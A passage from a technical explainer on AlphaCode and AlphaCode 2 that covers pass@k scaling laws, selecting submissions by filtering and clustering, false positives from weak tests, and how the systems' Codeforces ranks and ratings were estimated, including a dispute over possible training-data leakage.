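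Brown and colleagues also compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, using the same amount of compute for each. Taking more samples from the smaller model always worked better on MATH, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests. Like AlphaCode's curves, the CodeContests result shows that sampling is a poor substitute for a better model when the problems are hard.

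Errors in the CodeContests tests affect these numbers. Brown and colleagues ran the dataset's human solutions against its tests, and on 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, some programs listed as correct failed. Some of these problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, automatically altered test inputs break the rules in the problem statement. On such problems, a sample has to be correct and happen to produce the expected output, which lowers the success rate for reasons unrelated to programming ability.

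### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues fitted most of their curves with an exponentiated power law,

coverage ≈ exp(−a k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once coverage is high, this means that the share of unsolved problems falls roughly as a k^(−b). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is odd. On any single problem the chance of failure is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, and exponential decay is much faster than a power law.

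Their explanation is again the spread of success rates. Suppose that close to zero, the density of problems with success rate p is C p^(b−1), for some constant C. The average chance of failure after k samples is then about

∫ (1 − p)^k C p^(b−1) dp.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of the result. Substitute z = pk. For large k, the term (1 − z/k)^k is nearly e^(−z), and collecting the powers of k gives

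C k^(−b) ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. The easy problems drop out of the calculation because they were solved long before. At any stage most of the failures come from problems with success rates around 1/k or lower, and as k grows a power-law density always leaves the right number of these behind. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: if failures follow a power law, then the density of success rates near zero must have this form.

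Halving the share of unsolved problems takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, where b is the exponent of the power law. If success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the number of samples must double. It takes ten times as many at b = 0.3 and about a thousand times as many at b = 0.1. As b approaches zero, the density of success rates approaches 1/p, which puts equal numbers of problems in every tenfold range of p. This is the benchmark in the table above. The power law then becomes a straight line when plotted against log k, so it is hard to tell a power law with small b from a straight line over the few tenfold increases in k that anyone has measured.

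Schaeffer and colleagues checked their theory against Brown and colleagues' Pythia results on 128 MATH problems. On each problem, the chance that every sample failed fell exponentially with the number of samples, though independent sampling almost guarantees this. The more informative finding is that the distribution of measured success rates across problems had a tail near zero with the shape the theory requires.

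Unlike AlphaCode's curves, Brown and colleagues' curves for models from the same family had similar S shapes, shifted sideways, so raising coverage from one level to another took about the same multiple of samples for each model. This would happen if a better model multiplied every success rate by the same factor, whereas AlphaCode's larger models seem to have gained more on harder problems. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a curve of the form exp(−a k^(−b)), plotted against log k, is steepest where coverage is about 37%. Below that level, a model whose curve lies further to the left is on a steeper stretch at any given k. This would make AlphaCode's larger models look steeper at equal k, but it wouldn't explain why the 41B model's advantage in samples grew from tenfold to a hundredfold.

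*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses a mathematical model of learning simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, the exponent eventually stops depending on training, because once the learner's systematic errors on the hardest cases are negligible, only the noise inherent in those cases matters. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for programs, where a new idea can make a hopeless problem easy.

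### Predicting the result of samples nobody has drawn

To predict the success rate with a million samples per problem from results with a hundred, developers usually plot the measured points on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several faults in this method. The points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only at large numbers of samples. If the failure rate is the sum of two power laws, a large term that shrinks quickly can hide a small one that shrinks slowly, and the fitted line will follow the wrong one.

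Kazdan and colleagues estimate how success rates are distributed across problems. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the number of successes on each problem. From this they calculate pass@k for any k. They also draw more samples on the hardest problems. Distinguishing a success rate of 25% from one of 75% doesn't help predict pass@1,000, because at either rate 1,000 samples would almost certainly include a correct program. With 10,000 samples in total, their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of drawing 10,000 samples per problem.

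Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that any such forecast depends on its assumption about the distribution. Suppose each problem is sampled once and half of the samples are correct. Every problem might have a success rate of 50%, in which case ten samples would solve nearly all of them. Or half the problems might have a rate of 100% and the other half zero, in which case more samples would never help. Adding more problems would not settle which is true. Singh and Singh prove that, in general, the pooled results of n samples per problem do not determine pass@k beyond k = n, however many problems there are.

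They measured the uncertainty on Brown and colleagues' data. The larger Llama 3 model solved about 16% of 140 CodeContests problems with 16 samples per problem. Results from 16 samples would be compatible with a solve rate anywhere from 22% to 50% at 1,000 samples, and the actual rate was about 29%. With 64 samples per problem, the range narrowed to almost a single value.

The width of the range depends on where the hard problems lie. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same model had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 on one problem and above 20% on each of the other 126. A smooth beta distribution cannot represent a single outlier like this, and its forecast of the remaining failures at 1,000 samples was too low by a factor of more than 85. Contest sets are small and contain many unusual problems, so forecasts for them call for similar caution.

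### A rising price instead of a hard limit

Bay and Yearick show that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems with a success rate above zero. Only problems with a success rate of exactly zero keep this limit below 1, and a language model seldom gives a program a probability of exactly zero. The formula that turns its scores into token probabilities always yields a positive number, so every program that fits in the output has some chance of appearing.

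Taking more samples does not always raise the chance of a correct program. AlphaCode's output was limited to 768 tokens, so it could not solve a problem that needs a longer program. Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step discards the least likely tokens, those that together hold the last 5% of the probability. If every correct program contains a discarded token, sampling will never produce a correct program. Li and colleagues sampled without such a cutoff.

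A finite number of samples cannot show that a success rate is zero. The larger Llama 3 model produced no correct program for 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 samples each. A problem with a success rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce no success 5% of the time, so the result suggests only that most of these rates are below that level. Some of the 87 problems may have a rate of 1 in 100,000 and could be solved with ten times as many samples. Others may have a rate of 1 in 10^50, which is zero for practical purposes.

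With 10,000 samples, Llama 3 solved 53 of the 140 problems, or 38%, about 9 percentage points more than with 1,000. The problems date from 2021 and Llama 3 came out in 2024, so its training data may have included some of them, which makes the absolute scores hard to interpret.

AlphaCode's 41B model solved 31.8% of the validation problems with a million samples per problem. If every further tenfold increase had added another 3.6 points, reaching 50% would have taken about a hundred billion samples per problem. If the unsolved share had instead kept falling as a power law at its latest rate, it would have taken about a trillion. Even at the speed of the much smaller 1B model, one chip would need nearly 700 years to generate a hundred billion samples for a single problem. These extrapolations go far beyond the data and leave out any added difficulty in choosing the ten submissions, so the true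 numbers could be quite different.

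## Choosing ten submissions from a million programs

AlphaCode chose its ten submissions by running every sample on the example tests, then grouping those that passed by their outputs on further inputs. AlphaCode 2 used the same two steps and added a model that scores programs.

### What the example tests remove

In Li and colleagues' experiments with the 41B model, 0.73% of samples passed the example tests, or about 7,300 programs from a pool of a million. But on about 8% of the validation problems none of the million samples passed, while on many others tens of thousands did. AlphaCode 2 had a better generator, and its filter left an average of 50,000 programs per problem, according to Google DeepMind, so the later steps had more to sort.

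Validation problems have only 1.5 example tests on average, although one test may contain several cases, such as the four pairs in "Backspace". Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct.

The filter can also reject correct programs. Li and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the validation problems accept several right answers. On these problems, a program fails the filter if its answer differs from the one in the statement. For the Codeforces evaluation, the researchers replaced the printed answers on such problems with the ones most human solutions produced. A system competing live could not have done this, and the change affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved.

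Even if the filter keeps every correct program, random picks from the survivors usually fail. If 1% of the survivors are correct, ten random picks include a correct one with probability

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%.

An even chance would require 6.7% of the survivors to be correct.

Drawing more samples does not raise this share. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, and f the chance that a wrong sample passes the example tests. The correct share of the survivors is then about

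p / (p + (1 − p)f),

which does not depend on the number of samples. With p = 1 in 100,000 and f = 1 in 1,000, a million samples leave about 10 correct survivors and 1,000 wrong ones. Ten million leave about 100 and 10,000, and ten random picks do no better than before.

### Grouping programs by what they print

Many of the surviving programs have different code but behave the same way. If one of them is wrong, submitting another wastes an attempt. Identifying these duplicates requires more test inputs than the problem statement provides, so Li and colleagues trained a second model to write them. It had the same design and GitHub pre-training as the program generator, and it learned to predict a problem's test inputs from its statement.

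This model writes inputs without the correct outputs, which are unavailable during a contest. The selector ran up to 8,192 surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and grouped programs that printed the same outputs into clusters. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it went through them again in the same order and took a second program from each.

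For instance, the three programs described earlier for "Backspace" all pass its example tests, and so does one that prints YES whenever s contains t. Two short inputs are enough to separate most of them.

| Program | Can "abc" become "a"? | Can "abc" become "ab"? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches backwards (correct) | YES | NO |
| Tries every pattern (right but too slow) | YES | NO |
| Checks whether s ends with t (wrong) | NO | NO |
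| Checks whether s contains t (wrong) | YES | YES |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 programs survive the example tests. Of these, 600 check the ending, 370 check whether s contains t, 20 try every pattern, and 10 match backwards and are correct. Ten random picks include a correct program 9.6% of the time. The two inputs in the table split the programs into clusters of 600, 370 and 30. The smallest cluster receives three of the ten submissions, and at least one of those three is correct 72% of the time. A long input would separate the 20 programs that try every pattern, which would run out of time, from the 10 correct ones. The correct programs would then have their own cluster, and the fourth submission would succeed.

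The correct cluster is the smallest in this example, but Li and colleagues found that starting with the largest worked best. They suggest this is because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike. If an input is valid and has only one right output, every correct program must print it.

Wrong programs also agree when they share a tempting mistake, as the 600 do here. Correct programs may disagree when a problem accepts several answers. They may also disagree on invalid inputs, such as a number outside the problem's limits, because they don't have to handle those in any particular way. The trained model sometimes generated invalid inputs, so some correct programs ended up in different clusters, and some clusters held both correct and incorrect programs.

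Picking from the largest clusters first is a kind of majority vote with ten winners, and it has a limit too. As the pool grows, each behaviour's share of the survivors settles near a fixed value. If no cluster mixes correct and incorrect programs, the method succeeds when the correct behaviour is among the ten most common, and further samples do not change the outcome. AlphaCode's results did not improve when the researchers clustered more than 8,192 programs or used more than 50 inputs. An ordinary majority vote, with one winner, can stop improving much earlier. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that majority-vote accuracy for the smaller Llama 3 model stayed near 43% on a set of mathematics problems, although pass@k reached 98%.

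### AlphaCode 2's scoring model

AlphaCode 2 kept the ten largest clusters. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a second copy of Gemini Pro to estimate the probability that a program is correct, and AlphaCode 2 submitted the program with the highest estimate from each cluster.

The scoring model could therefore help only when a cluster contained programs that behaved differently from one another. In "Backspace", for instance, it could choose a program that matches backwards over one that tries every pattern. It could not select a correct program from the eleventh-largest cluster, because the selector had already discarded that cluster because of its size.

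Google DeepMind credits Gemini Pro with significant gains in both the generator and the scoring model, but did not publish results for AlphaCode 2 without scoring, so the contribution of scoring is unknown. The selector as a whole still missed correct programs. When people added filtering rules for each problem, the system's estimated rank rose from the 85th percentile to above the 90th. Filtering rules add no programs to the pool, so the improvement must have come from better selection.

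### What each step added

Li and colleagues plotted how four ways of choosing submissions performed as the number of samples grew. Random picks from the unfiltered pool did no better as the pool grew, because a random program from a large pool is no more likely to be correct than one from a small pool. Only 0.59% of the 1B model's samples passed the example tests, so at most that share could be correct, and ten random picks could solve at most 5.9% of the problems on average.

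With a million samples, filtering on the example tests and then picking at random solved 24.2% of problems. Clustering after the filter raised this to 28.4%. Filtering therefore added at least 18 percentage points and clustering about 4. Pass@k, which measures the result of perfect selection, was well above the other three curves.

The gain from clustering depended on the size of the pool, as the solve rates on the validation set show.

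| Generator and selector | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, filter only | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 1B, filter and clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| 41B, filter only | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41B, filter and clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

For the 1B model, 1,000 samples left an average of about six survivors, so on most problems the system could submit them all and clustering was unnecessary. A million samples left about 5,900. For both models, clustering with 100,000 samples did about as well as the filter alone with a million. The added computation was running some of the survivors on 50 extra inputs.

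The 41B model's gain of 4.1 points at 1,000 samples is harder to explain, since few programs in that pool passed the filter there also. On the test set, the gain was 0.8 points. The researchers trained one model of this size, so part of the 4.1-point gain may be due to chance. At a million samples, the 41B model with clustering solved 34.2% of the validation problems, or about 40 of 117.

### The size of the selection gap

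Li and colleagues describe the distance between clustering and perfect selection as "a large gap" but give no pass@k figure for a million samples. They do report that, with a million samples, the 41B model produced at least one program that passed the example tests on 92.3% of the validation problems. Perfect selection could not have solved more than that, so the gap was at most 58 percentage points. It could be much smaller, because on many problems every program that passed the example tests may have been wrong.

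In the Codeforces evaluation, the researchers ran the selector three times on ten contests, using the same samples each time but shuffling their order and generating new inputs for clustering. The first run stopped after ten submissions per problem, while the other two continued beyond ten. Across all three runs, AlphaCode solved 23 problems, so the pool held a correct program for at least those 23. The runs solved 15, 18 and 17 of them within ten submissions.

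The selector's hit rate, the share it solved of the problems it could have solved, was therefore at most 72% on average. It may have been much lower, since the pool could have held correct programs for other problems that none of the runs solved. If the same upper limit applied to the validation set, perfect selection from a million samples would have solved at least 47% of the problems, compared with the actual 34%, a selection gap of at least 13 points. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets contain different problems.

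Some of the misses were on easy problems. On one with a difficulty rating of 900, the selector submitted 359 wrong programs before a correct one. On another, rated 800, the first run found no correct program in ten attempts, the second succeeded after 345 wrong submissions, and the third after seven. All three runs used the same pool of programs, so their results differed because of the order of the samples, the clustering inputs and the random choice of programs within clusters.

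### Why large pools contain more false positives

A false positive is a wrong program that passes a set of tests. False positives that pass the example tests waste submissions, and those that pass a benchmark's full tests inflate its scores. Li and colleagues found that 4% of accepted programs were wrong on CodeContests, compared with about 60% on APPS, an older collection of programming problems, and 30% on HumanEval, an older set of short exercises used to test Codex.

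The rates for the older benchmarks came from smaller pools, with 10,000 samples per problem on APPS and 200 on HumanEval, compared with a million on CodeContests. More samples make false positives more common because rare mistakes get more chances to appear. Suppose one sample in 100,000 has a bug that the tests miss. Such a program would probably not appear among 1,000 human submissions, so the tests would look adequate, but a million samples would contain about ten.

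Sampling finds correct programs for easy problems early, so the apparent solutions that turn up only in a large pool are the most likely to be false. If only one sample in 100 million solves a problem, a million samples will almost certainly contain no correct program, but may contain many that pass weak tests.

Li and colleagues' results by difficulty may show this. With 100,000 samples and ten submissions, the 41B model appeared to solve 32% of the eight hardest validation problems, rated 3200 or more, but only 17% of those rated 1200 to 1500. On the test set, it solved none of the twelve problems in the hardest group. The researchers attribute the high solve rates on hard problems to tests that accept slow programs and to the small number of problems in each group.

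### The limits of resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ask in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* whether a weak model can match a strong one by generating programs until one passes the available tests. They sampled from models including GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 family on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked each one against the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

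Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. On a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list, one wrong program converted decimals to whole numbers but still passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The authors conclude that resampling has a limit that a larger budget cannot raise. Suppose that 70% of a weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct, and that a strong model's first attempt is correct 80% of the time. However many programs the weak model generates, each one that passes still has only a 70% chance of being correct. For this reason, several of the weaker models could not match a single sample from GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks whose original tests were poor.

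Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to accepting a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, it was best to stop after at most five attempts for each of the four models they plotted. Later attempts did more harm than good because the tasks still unsolved by then were mostly hard, and a program that passed the tests on a hard task was more likely to be wrong.

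Iyengar gives an exact formula for this ceiling. Let s be the chance that a sample passes the selector's tests, and a the chance that it passes and is correct. If the selector submits one random survivor from k samples, its chance of success is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

The first factor is the share of surviving samples that are correct, and the second is the chance that at least one sample survives. As k grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the result approaches a/s. For example, a problem might have 0.1% correct samples, all of which pass, while 0.4% of the wrong samples also pass.

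| Samples | The pool contains a correct program | The submitted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 19.9% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 20.0% |

With ten samples, the imperfect tests barely lower the success rate, because rarely more than one program passes them. By 1,000 samples the success rate has nearly reached its ceiling, and beyond that larger pools only widen the selection gap.

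Contest rules make the limit on selection less severe, because the judge also acts as a selector by reporting when a submission succeeds. Ten random survivors from this pool would include a correct one 89% of the time. Wrong submissions also carry little penalty in a contest, so the advice to stop after five attempts does not apply. The limit remains on problems where correct programs make up a tiny share of the survivors, which are the problems that need a large pool.

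Iyengar repeated part of the analysis on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests and found that wrong programs from more capable generators were more likely to pass the tests. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have more false positives, because the first result is a share of wrong programs and the second is a share of accepted programs. Suppose a weak model is correct 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass. About 31% of its accepted programs are then wrong. If a strong model is correct 80% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, only about 2% of its accepted programs are wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

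The formula assumes that the selector only accepts or rejects programs and then picks at random from those it accepts. Clustering does better by comparing the surviving programs with one another. A scoring model can also do better if the selector submits the top-scoring program, because success then depends on the share of correct programs among those with the highest scores. That share may still be low, because a scoring model may give its highest scores to programs with certain mistakes. Using several models does not necessarily help. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were judged correct by at least six of eight language models.

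The ceiling depends on the selector as well as the generator, and a more accurate selector raises it. *T1* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which the generator produces one of two answers, one right and one wrong, with equal probability. In that case, a judge that rejects wrong answers more reliably makes the chosen answer more likely to be correct for any pool of two or more. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the shortfall from perfect selection in a more general setting, using the generator's coverage of good answers and the judge's error rates.

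### Better tests and who can use them

Much of the work since 2025 has focused on improving the tests. Language models have difficulty writing large, valid inputs directly, so *CodeContests+* (2025) has a model write a program that generates them. The program takes settings such as input size, and a separate validator rejects any input that breaks the rules in the problem statement. *AutoCode* (2025) uses every possible small input, large random inputs, and inputs designed to make slow programs exceed the time limit.

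Random inputs are often not enough to expose a slow program. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem where a program must add up the distances from every point in a tree to the root. A naive program walks each path separately. It finishes quickly on random trees, because their average depth grows only like log n, where n is the number of points. If the tree is a single chain, the number of steps grows like n², and a large input makes the program time out.

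To find such inputs, He and colleagues ask a language model to describe several flawed solutions to a problem, work out when each would fail, and write a program that generates those cases. Their tests raised the share of accepted programs that were correct by about 11 percentage points on average compared with earlier generated tests, and by up to 40 points on harder problems.

Generated tests still miss some errors. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark built from major contests, recruited 67 competitive programmers to write tests against the collected wrong programs that automatic tests had failed to reject. *CodeHacker* (2026) uses a language-model agent to generate inputs that break flawed solutions, and tested it on 2,000 problems from *CodeContests+*. It had to repair the checkers for problems with several right answers, because weak original checkers could give false verdicts. Official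 contest tests also have gaps, according to *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), so a contest judge's verdict is strong evidence but not proof.

These improvements answer Stroebl and colleagues more fully for benchmarks than for contestants, because they rely on trusted solutions, and a contestant who had one would not need the tests. The method of He and colleagues runs up to eight human solutions on each generated input to get the expected outputs, and keeps the tests only if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of them. *CodeContests+* and the auditing experiments also rely on a trusted solution.

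A contestant can still use part of the method. AlphaCode's clustering needed only inputs, and OpenAI's later o1-ioi and NVIDIA's GenCluster also grouped programs by their outputs. A slow program can sometimes supply the missing answers. In "Backspace", the program that tries every pattern is easy to write and gives the right answer for any short string, which is enough to expose both wrong rules. It is too slow for long strings, but the selector can reject a program that runs out of time on them without knowing the right answer.

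## What rank AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 reached

AlphaCode placed slightly below the middle of the field in ten Codeforces contests. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 would have placed above 85% of entrants in twelve later contests. The researchers ran both systems after the contests had ended and worked out where each would have finished, so the ranks also depend on their assumptions about timing, penalties and the field.

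### AlphaCode in ten contests

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on every Codeforces contest from 1 to 28 December 2021 with more than 5,000 participants. They pooled candidate samples from the 41B and 9B models. This mixture had solved 35.5% of the validation problems, slightly more than the 41B model alone, but it later did no better than that model on the test set.

Codeforces scores depend on how early a contestant solves each problem, so the researchers had to assign a time to every correct submission. They simulated 7,500 of Google's AI chips drawing samples throughout a two-hour contest. For each problem, the selector made its first submission after 12 minutes, more after an hour and the rest after 108 minutes, or sooner if enough samples had passed the example tests. Clustering added two minutes each time. The researchers then sent the chosen programs to the Codeforces judge and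 computed a score under the contest's rules, including penalties for wrong submissions. They looked up the matching place for that score on the official scoreboard.

On average, 54.3% of entrants did better than AlphaCode, which puts it at about the 46th percentile. DeepMind (2022) announced this as a rank within the top 54%. AlphaCode's average rank would have been in the top 48.4% with no time penalty and in the top 77.2% with the largest possible one. The estimate is closer to 48.4% because both people and AlphaCode tend to solve the easy problems early. With fewer chips, AlphaCode would find correct programs later, and its rank would move towards 77.2%.

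The average covers three runs on the same pool of samples.

| Run | Problems solved within ten submissions | Rank with ten submissions | Rank with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | top 60.3% | not measured |
| Second | 18 | top 50.8% | top 49.5% |
| Third | 17 | top 51.9% | top 48.2% |
| Average | 16.7 | top 54.3% | top 48.8% |

With the limit of ten submissions, AlphaCode made an average of 2.4 for each problem it solved. Without the limit, it made 28.8. Lifting the limit improved its average rank in the second and third runs from top 51.4% to top 48.8%, or by about 2.5 points. Comparing the overall averages gives a larger gain of 5.5 points, because the average without the limit leaves out the first run, which was the worst.

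Codeforces penalizes wrong submissions only on problems that the contestant eventually solves. AlphaCode could therefore submit ten wrong solutions to a problem it never solved and lose no points.

Small differences had large effects on AlphaCode's rank. In one contest, all three runs solved only the easiest problem within ten submissions. The second and third runs solved it on the first attempt within three minutes and placed in the top 47.2% and 48.9%. The first run took five attempts and ten minutes and placed in the top 91.2%. Thousands of people had solved only that problem, so penalties for time and failed attempts decided their order. In another contest, solving one more problem, rated 800, moved AlphaCode from the top 62.3% to the top 32.1%.

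AlphaCode reached the middle of the field almost entirely by solving easy problems. It solved 19 problems within ten submissions in at least one run. Of these, 16 had a difficulty rating of 1100 or lower, and the hardest was rated 1700. AlphaCode also solved a problem rated 1800, but only after 91 wrong submissions.

### Why the same result is also the 72nd percentile

Li and colleagues estimated AlphaCode's rating by reproducing the Codeforces rating method. Their version matched the ratings of real participants to within 15 points. They treated AlphaCode as a new user and updated its rating after each of the ten contests, in order. Its average rating over the three runs was 1238, which put it above 72% of recently active users.

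The same performance put AlphaCode at the 46th percentile of contest entrants and the 72nd percentile of all recent users. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger users compete more often, so they make up a larger share of the entrants in any one contest than of all recent users.

Suppose a site has 100 strong users who enter every contest and 300 weak users who each enter one contest in three. A typical contest has 100 strong entrants and 100 weak ones. A system that beats all the weak users and none of the strong ones finishes ahead of 50% of the entrants but is rated above 75% of the site's users.

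### AlphaCode 2 and the 85th percentile

Google DeepMind chose 12 contests with more than 8,000 participants each, either from Division 2 or from rounds open to both Division 1 and Division 2. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the 77 problems from these contests, and the original AlphaCode solved 25%.

Google DeepMind ranked AlphaCode 2 by a different method from the one Li and colleagues had used. In each contest, it divided every human score by the best human score, so that the winner had 1. It averaged the resulting curves of score against percentile over the 12 contests, then found where AlphaCode 2's average score fell on the combined curve. This placed AlphaCode 2 at the 87th percentile, though the report's text gives a more cautious figure, the 85th. On the same chart, the original AlphaCode is at the 46th. To allow for time penalties, Google DeepMind assumed that AlphaCode 2 attempted the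 problems from easiest to hardest and finished sampling for the last one at the two-hour mark.

Averaging scores before converting them to a percentile can overstate the rank of a contestant with uneven results. Suppose that in every contest the median entrant has 10% of the winner's score, an entrant at the 90th percentile has 30%, and one at the 99th has 60%. A system that scores 10% in one contest and 60% in another has an average percentile of about 75, but its average score of 35% would place it above the 90th percentile.

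AlphaCode 2's performance varied between contests. In its two best, it outperformed more than 99.5% of participants. Google DeepMind did not publish its results for each contest, so the size of the variation is unknown. The higher estimate of its rank, above the 90th percentile, relied on filtering rules written by humans, so it measures what a human and the system achieved together.

### An outside reconstruction

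A Codeforces user who posts as Chilli found the accounts Google DeepMind had used and recalculated the result from the accounts' public submissions. He picked out a full run from late October 2023 and recorded which problems the system had solved in 11 of the 12 contests, and after how many wrong attempts. He then compared each score with the contest scoreboard to find the rating of people who had done equally well.

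Google DeepMind reported that the run solved 43% of the problems. Chilli put the system's average rating at about 1630, roughly 400 points above the original AlphaCode. That is just enough for the Codeforces title of expert, whereas Google DeepMind had placed the system between expert and the next title, candidate master. One reader replied that a median might be a better summary than an average, because a person rated 1778 would beat the system about half the time. The average is well below 1778, which suggests that a few very poor contests pulled it down, including one in which the system performed at a rating of 1104.

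Chilli also found that 11 of the 12 contests were Division 2 rounds, where the strongest users do not count in the official ranking. The contests were several months old and were not consecutive. The organisers declared one of them unrated halfway through, and many people probably stopped trying then. None of this shows that Google DeepMind chose contests to improve the result, but a fixed selection rule like the one Li and colleagues used would have removed the doubt.

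Speed accounted for some of the system's rating. In one round it performed at a 2196 level, although people rated as low as 1640 had solved the same problems. Chilli regarded this advantage as partly fair, since a machine can work on several problems at once. But it makes the rating overstate the difficulty of the problems the system could solve. Apart from one remarkable exception, the system solved only four problems rated above 1600, the hardest rated 2200.

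### Penalties and feedback

Google DeepMind's report describes a simulated time penalty but does not mention a penalty for wrong submissions. Some readers objected that a human would have lost points for the same failed attempts. Ordinary Codeforces rounds usually deduct 50 points for each wrong submission before the correct one, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of language models trained by reinforcement learning.

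Chilli included these penalties in his reconstruction and still obtained a rating of about 1630, which largely answers this objection. The 85th percentile comes from a different calculation, so we cannot tell from his result how much the penalties would change it.

More recent experiments suggest that the penalty is usually modest but occasionally severe. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on eight contests and compared submitting a correct program first with submitting all the failures first. With nine attempts per problem, the order changed DeepSeek v3.1's rating by an average of 70 points. The largest change for any model in a single contest was 394 points.

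Simulated entry also gave the systems better feedback than people receive. During many Codeforces contests, the judge runs a submission only on "pretests", a subset of the hidden tests, and runs the rest after the contest. A person whose program passes the pretests may learn too late that it is wrong. AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 submitted to finished contests, so they could get the full result immediately and submit another program if one failed. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which adopted AlphaCode's limit of ten submissions, acknowledges this difference. Li and colleagues also left out the "hacking" phase of some contests, in which people earn points by finding inputs that break other contestants' programs, though they considered its effect small.

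Time is the main handicap for human contestants. Many could solve more of the problems in a week than in two hours, while AlphaCode ran on thousands of chips for those two hours. Its rank reflects results under contest rules and is weak evidence of what people or AlphaCode could do with more time.

### The demonstration problem

The only problem rated above 2200 that AlphaCode 2 had solved in Chilli's list was "The Maximum Prefix", a problem rated 3200 from a 2023 round. Google DeepMind used it to demonstrate the system. In the same contest, AlphaCode 2 needed seven attempts at the second problem.

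Codeforces users soon noticed that its program closely resembled the official solution, which had been online for months before the evaluation. The main loops had the same structure, while several programs people wrote during the contest looked quite different. The users suspected leakage, meaning that the problem or its solution had been in the training data.

Chilli was also concerned, though he took the results at face value for his analysis. He linked to a reply on X from Rémi Leblond, one of the project's leads, who said the team had searched the pre-training data for the problem, its solutions and its tutorial and found no copies. Leblond also said that the pre-trained model could not solve the problem, that the fine-tuning data ended well before the contest, and that AlphaCode 2's raw solve rate on this problem was several orders of magnitude lower than on problems from its training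 set. A team member repeated the denial in the Codeforces thread, linked to Leblond's post, and said that the system solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on.

Leblond also said the programs looked alike because the team had been debugging in public and all the submissions came from one small cluster. Other Codeforces users pointed out that the solution is very short, which leaves few ways to write it. Leblond hypothesized that the early success came from an unusually thorough example test for this problem. If so, few wrong programs would have survived the filter, and selecting a correct one would have been easy.

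The low solve rate is good evidence against the simplest form of leakage, in which the model trained repeatedly on the problem and memorised the answer. It is weaker evidence against slight exposure, such as one paraphrased copy of the tutorial among billions of pages. With a million samples, exposure that raised the chance of success to one in 100,000 per sample would be enough to produce correct solutions. The search for copies addresses this possibility, but outsiders cannot repeat it because Google DeepMind has not released the data.

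Without the disputed problem, AlphaCode 2 would have solved 32 of the 77 problems instead of 33, lowering its solve rate from 43% to 42%. Its estimated percentile could change more, because hard problems are worth more points and Google DeepMind averaged scores. Chilli and others asked for a live contest, which would have settled the dispute.

### Why percentiles from different studies do not line up

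OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) placed the reasoning model o1-preview, which had a rating of 1258, at the 62nd percentile of human competitors. AlphaCode had a lower rating, 1238, but Li and colleagues placed it at the 72nd percentile. The two percentiles use reference groups that differ in date and definition.

| Result | Percentile | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, average contest rank | 46th | Entrants in ten contests, December 2021 |
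| AlphaCode, rating of 1238 | 72nd | Users who had competed in the previous six months |
| The same rating in the *CodeElo* table | 61st | Codeforces users, November 2024 |
| o1-preview, rating of 1258 | 62nd | Active users, 2024 |
| AlphaCode 2, average score | 85th | Entrants in 12 contests, mostly Division 2 |

The two figures from 2024 agree closely, so most of the ten-point gap probably comes from changes in the user base or in who counts as active. o1-preview and AlphaCode look almost equally good on the 2024 figures, but AlphaCode looks clearly better on the percentiles as published. AlphaCode 2's percentile is on a different scale again, because it compares the system with the people who entered particular contests.

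The ratings also depend on how they are calculated. Li and colleagues derived submission times from a simulated set of chips. For its later model o3, OpenAI gave each solved problem the median score of people who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. *LiveCodeBench Pro* estimates a rating from the difficulty of the problems a model solves and fails, not from contest ranks, so its method would give AlphaCode 2 no credit for speed.

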